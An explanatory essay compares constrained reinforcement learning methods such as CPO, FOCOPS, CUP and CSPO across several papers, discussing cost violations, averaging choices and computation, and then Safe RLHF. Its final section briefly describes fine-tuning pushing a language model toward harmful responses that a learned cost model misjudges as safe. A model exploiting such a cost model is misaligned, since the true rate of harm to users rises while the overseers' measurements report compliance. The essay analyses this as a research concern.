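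FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six robots, but CPO was the only one of the four methods whose average cost was within the limit on every robot. FOCOPS exceeded the limit slightly, by 0.2% on HalfCheetah and 3% on Swimmer. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four robots, by almost 9% on HalfCheetah. On two versions of Circle with a limit of 50, every method's average cost was at most 50.4, and FOCOPS earned the most reward. So in this paper, FOCOPS improved on CPO in reward but not in safety.

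Zhang and colleagues also tested one policy per method on ten unseen random seeds, choosing the run with the highest return among those that ended within the limit. The FOCOPS policy chosen for the humanoid task had a cost of 21.58 ± 0.74, about 7% over its limit. Choosing a run this way favours policies that happened to have low costs in the last batch of episodes, so some increase on new seeds is expected. An engineer who selects a policy for deployment this way should measure its cost again on fresh episodes.

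### The same algorithms, two years later

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* repeats several of these tests with almost the same limits. Its method, CUP, takes gradient steps to increase reward, then uses more gradient steps and a running multiplier to move the policy back towards the limit. The costs of the older methods differ greatly between the two papers. In the table, 2020 refers to the FOCOPS paper and 2022 to the CUP paper.

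| Robot and limit | CPO, 2020 | CPO, 2022 | FOCOPS, 2020 | FOCOPS, 2022 | PPO-Lagrangian, 2020 | PPO-Lagrangian, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 103 | 100.25 | 120.76 | 102.75 | 101.31 | 98.78 | 112.45 |
| Hopper, 83 | 80.39 | 76.60 | 81.84 | 102.30 | 81.29 | 83.28 |
| Swimmer, 24.5 | 23.88 | 42.07 | 25.29 | 26.54 | 24.72 | 54.91 |
| Humanoid, 20 | 15.83 | 26.13 | 18.63 | 20.04 | 18.89 | 22.94 |

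Between the two papers, CPO's cost on Ant goes from 3% below the limit to 17% above it, and FOCOPS's cost on Hopper goes from 1% below to 23% above. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain this, since both papers used ten seeds and the reported uncertainty in CPO's cost on Ant is only 0.67 in one and 4.80 in the other.

The returns differ even more between the two papers. On Humanoid, CPO's return was 3,953 in the FOCOPS paper and 327 in the CUP paper, while FOCOPS's was 4,530 and 543, respectively. The agents in the CUP paper had apparently learned much less about walking, so the two papers may report costs from different stages of learning.

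Both papers list nearly the same settings, including two hidden layers of 64 units, a discount factor of 0.99, a trust region of 0.01 for CPO and a KL weight of 1.5 for FOCOPS. A few other explanations remain.

- **Code.** Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of CPO, based on a public implementation by Achiam. The CUP paper's version came from OpenAI's code for Safety Gym. This could explain CPO's results but not those of FOCOPS, for which the CUP paper used the official code.
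- **Batch size.** The batch grew from 2,048 steps to 5,000, while the minibatches stayed at 64 samples. Without early stopping, FOCOPS would therefore take about 780 gradient steps between two updates of the multiplier, compared with 320 before. The multiplier's step size remained 0.01, so it may have lagged further behind the policy.
- **Averaging.** The FOCOPS paper averages 100 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The CUP paper averages the last 500 iterations, or 2.5 million steps. Its window is at least 25 times as long and may include policies from well before the end of training.
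- **Training length.** A shorter run would fit the low returns on Humanoid, although a long averaging window could also lower them.

The published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes. Results differ between the two papers about as much as they differ between methods within each paper, so a ranking from either paper is fragile.

### Does the convex approximation cause the violations?

The CUP paper links the violations of CPO and PCPO to their convex approximations, and its tables show CPO above the limit on seven of nine tasks. In the FOCOPS paper, CPO makes the same approximation but stays within the limit on all eight tasks. Five tasks appear in both papers. CPO exceeds the limit on three of those five in the CUP paper and on none in the FOCOPS paper, so something other than the approximation must account for at least part of the difference.

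Methods without a convex approximation also exceeded the limit in the CUP paper's experiments. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 54.91, more than twice the limit, compared with 42.07 for CPO.

Comparing PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian is the closest thing to a controlled test. Both use a running multiplier, but only TRPO-Lagrangian relies on Taylor expansions and the Fisher matrix. If those expansions were a major cause of violations, TRPO-Lagrangian should be clearly worse at staying within the limit.

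| Tasks with an average cost above the limit | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS paper, 8 tasks | 3 | 5 |
| CUP paper, 9 tasks | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 9 of 17 | 10 of 17 |

The totals are almost equal, and the two papers' results point in opposite directions. The test is imperfect because the methods also used different caps on the multiplier and PPO clips its objective. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the cap in FOCOPS from 2 to 1, the cost on HalfCheetah rose from 47% to 61% of an unconstrained agent's, above the 50% limit. They describe FOCOPS as generally insensitive to the cap, which is fair for its reward but less so for its cost on HalfCheetah.

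CPO does worse in the CUP paper's Safety Gym experiments. The limit is 25 on each task, and the robot is either a simple point or a small car.

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 39.00 | 28.20 | 21.82 | 34.67 | 24.74 |
| PointButton | 69.61 | 25.15 | 30.37 | 18.56 | 26.67 |
| CarGoal | 30.50 | 23.00 | 29.64 | 25.50 | 30.81 |
| CarButton | 93.88 | 23.17 | 16.23 | 19.60 | 29.41 |

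CPO's costs on the two button tasks are far too high to count as nearly satisfying the constraint. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which shares much of CPO's method, stays close to the limit on both. This suggests that the problem comes more from how CPO handles the cost constraint, or from this implementation of CPO, than from Taylor expansions themselves.

CUP exceeds the limit on three of the four tasks. The paper's discussion is more favourable to CUP than its table. The discussion places the CUP policy on PointButton within the safe region, with a return of 21.27, but the table gives a return of 19.52 and a cost above the limit. The discussion also gives CPO a higher cost than CUP on CarGoal, but in the table CPO's cost is slightly lower.

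### Twelve methods in one library

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon reported a larger comparison in *CSPO*. They ran twelve methods on five locomotion tasks with a speed limit and four navigation tasks, all from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark with similar tasks. The cost limit was always 25, and each method trained for ten million steps with five seeds. All the methods ran in one software library, Omnisafe, so differences in code and averaging should matter less than in the earlier comparisons.

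The ranking of CSPO needs independent confirmation because it comes from the researchers who proposed the method. But they have no obvious stake in whether CPO beats FOCOPS or CUP, so they are better placed to compare those three methods than the people who invented them.

| Method | Taylor expansion in the update? | Humanoid | CarGoal | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes | 18.3 | 27.4 | 26.9 |
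| C-TRPO | Yes | 15.9 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 25.5 | 26.8 | 22.0 |
| FOCOPS | No | 26.7 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| CSPO | No | 18.0 | 24.0 | 23.7 |

Neither family is consistently within the limit. C-TRPO, whose trust region shrinks near the limit, stayed within it on all five locomotion tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 34.8 on CarButton. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four of the nine tasks, with a worst cost of 30.5 on Swimmer. CUP had a higher cost than CPO on Ant (26.6 against 19.6) and PointButton (30.1 against 25.0), the reverse of what CUP's own paper found.

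The kind of task seems to matter as much as the kind of method. CPO stayed well within the limit on the walking robots Ant and Humanoid, but it exceeded the limit on three navigation tasks and reached it on the fourth. A benchmark with only walking robots would therefore make CPO look safer than one with only navigation tasks.

Some of the violations are too small to mean much, although *CSPO* treats any average cost above 25 as a failure. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 25.49 ± 0.7 on Humanoid, and PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had 25.3 ± 0.4 on Ant. Multiplier methods are designed to hold the cost at the limit, so chance alone will often put it slightly above. CPO's cost of 33.3 on CarButton is a much larger violation.

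CSPO was the only method in the table above to stay within the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian is the most informative comparison, because CSPO without its correction is PPO-Lagrangian, and both used the same multiplier settings. The correction evidently helped, and it needs no convex approximation. But CSPO didn't always get the highest reward. On HalfCheetah its return was 2,008, compared with 2,871 for FOCOPS and 2,749 for C-TRPO, both of which stayed within the limit.

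Tuning may still have favoured CSPO. The strength of its correction was set separately for locomotion and navigation. CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian also used a multiplier step size of 0.035, compared with 0.01 for FOCOPS and CUP. A smaller step size makes the multiplier adjust more slowly, which tends to let violations last longer, however good the rest of the algorithm is.

### Final averages hide violations during training

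The main results in *CSPO* cover the final fifth of training, which is the last 100 of 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each. The scores are interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the values before averaging. This is sensible for reward, where one lucky run can distort the result, but it can hide the high-cost runs that matter most for safety. If five runs have costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 80, the ordinary mean is 34.4, but the mean of the middle three is 24, which would count as safe under a limit of 25.

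The paper also reports each method's violation frequency, the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, counted only after the first 30% of training. This excludes the first 150 epochs, or three million steps, so an agent that exceeded the limit in all of them could still have a violation frequency of zero.

The table shows the average number of violations per run for four methods.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
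|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 122.6 | 122.0 | 150.4 | 124.8 |
| Humanoid | 101.0 | 140.4 | 79.0 | 36.0 |
| PointGoal | 66.4 | 111.6 | 214.5 | 98.2 |
| PointButton | 104.0 | 82.6 | 130.2 | 126.0 |

These numbers appear to be counts of unsafe epochs. If they cover the same 350 epochs as the violation frequency, CSPO exceeded the limit in about 35% of them on Ant, although its final average cost there was 24.5. It exceeded the limit on Ant as often as PPO-Lagrangian did.

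The method with the lower final average can also have more violations during training. On Humanoid, CSPO's final average of 18.0 is well within the limit and FOCOPS's 26.7 is not, yet FOCOPS had fewer violations. CSPO is therefore the better choice if only the deployed policy matters, but it might not be if training must also be safe.

A count of violations also doesn't measure how long each one lasts or how large it is. *CSPO* measures duration. On PointGoal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs to return to the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21.5 for FOCOPS. Even 3.1 epochs is about 62,000 steps of unsafe behaviour. To measure size, Ray and colleagues proposed averaging the cost per step over the whole of training, which includes the early policies but lets cautious periods offset dangerous ones. Adding up only the excess over the limit would avoid this, because a policy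 below the limit would contribute zero.

The detailed violation counts in *CSPO* cover six methods that use multipliers but leave out CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO, so they can't show which family is safer during training. In the navigation test by Mestres and colleagues, which counted every policy, CPO broke the limit far less often than the primal-dual method. This is evidence for CPO's way of computing the multiplier, but it comes from one task with two versions of a simple robot.

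### Computing cost

The usual objection to CPO's running cost concerns the Fisher matrix H. The conjugate gradient method needs only products Hy for particular vectors y, and a program can obtain each one by differentiating twice, without ever storing H:

1. Compute the gradient of the average KL divergence with respect to the weights.
2. Take the dot product of this gradient with y, which gives a single number.
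3. Differentiate that number with respect to the weights. The result is Hy.

Each product takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary gradients. The FOCOPS and CUP papers both allow 10 conjugate gradient iterations for each of CPO's two linear systems, so an update needs about 20 products, equivalent to 40 gradients over the whole batch. The line search also evaluates the surrogates up to 10 times, which requires no gradients.

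FOCOPS goes through the same batch up to 10 times, in minibatches. By this count, CPO does around four times as much arithmetic per policy update as FOCOPS. *CSPO* allows CPO 15 iterations, which would make the ratio about six.

The ratio of running times could be quite different from the ratio of arithmetic, because FOCOPS takes up to 320 small steps one after another on a batch of 2,048 samples, whereas CPO performs a few dozen large operations that suit parallel hardware. An implementation of CPO can also compute the Fisher products on a tenth of the batch, and the two methods would then need similar amounts of arithmetic. *CSPO* says that second-order methods require a lot of computation but gives no running times.

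Training the networks that estimate future reward and cost can take more computation than the Fisher products. The FOCOPS and CUP papers both list 80 training iterations per update for these networks when the agent uses CPO, which exceeds the 40 gradient equivalents above if each iteration uses the full batch. The implementers chose this number, and it has nothing to do with convexity.

In each epoch, CSPO does the same computation as PPO-Lagrangian plus one gradient of the surrogate cost. Since the policy update already makes 10 passes through the batch, the extra gradient adds at most about a tenth to the update's computation.

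Solving a convex problem doesn't have to take much computation. RL-SGF, the method of Mestres and colleagues, solves one at every update without using the Fisher matrix.

On a physical robot, even CPO's extra computation may be minor compared with the time needed to collect data. A robot that takes 50 actions per second needs almost seven minutes to collect the 20,000 steps of one epoch in the CSPO experiments. Needing fewer steps or breaking less equipment could easily make up for a slower optimiser.

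### Fine-tuning language models

The case for a gradient method with a multiplier is stronger for very large networks. A language model with 7 billion weights would have a Fisher matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Conjugate gradients avoid storing it, but they still need about four working vectors as long as the list of weights, compared with two for Adam, and they require differentiating twice through the whole model. The gradient method also fits into existing training code much more easily.

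Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes this approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's preferences between responses, then fine-tunes the language model to score well on it. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. It then fine-tunes the language model to maximise expected reward, while a multiplier updated during training pushes the expected cost below a limit. This is close to PPO-Lagrangian in robotics and has the same lag.

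The constraint is again an average, here over prompts and responses. Harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs, so they can cancel out. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 9, the average is 0, and the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. A constraint on the share of harmful responses would rule this out, but it is harder to optimise with gradients because a small change in a response's score usually doesn't change its label.

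In language model fine-tuning, the cost is also predicted by another network, whereas in a simulated navigation task the simulator can check directly whether the robot has entered a hazard. The cost model can be wrong, and fine-tuning may push the language model towards harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe. The measured cost would then stay within the limit while the true rate of harm rose. Satisfying the constraint more exactly, with or without a convex approximation, wouldn't solve this problem.

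Dai, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned their model in three rounds and compared the models from each round, so their main safety results concern finished models. This is reasonable for a chatbot, because users never see the responses it generates during training. It would be less reasonable for a model that can run code or send messages while it learns, because any intermediate policy could do harm that a test of the finished model wouldn't detect.
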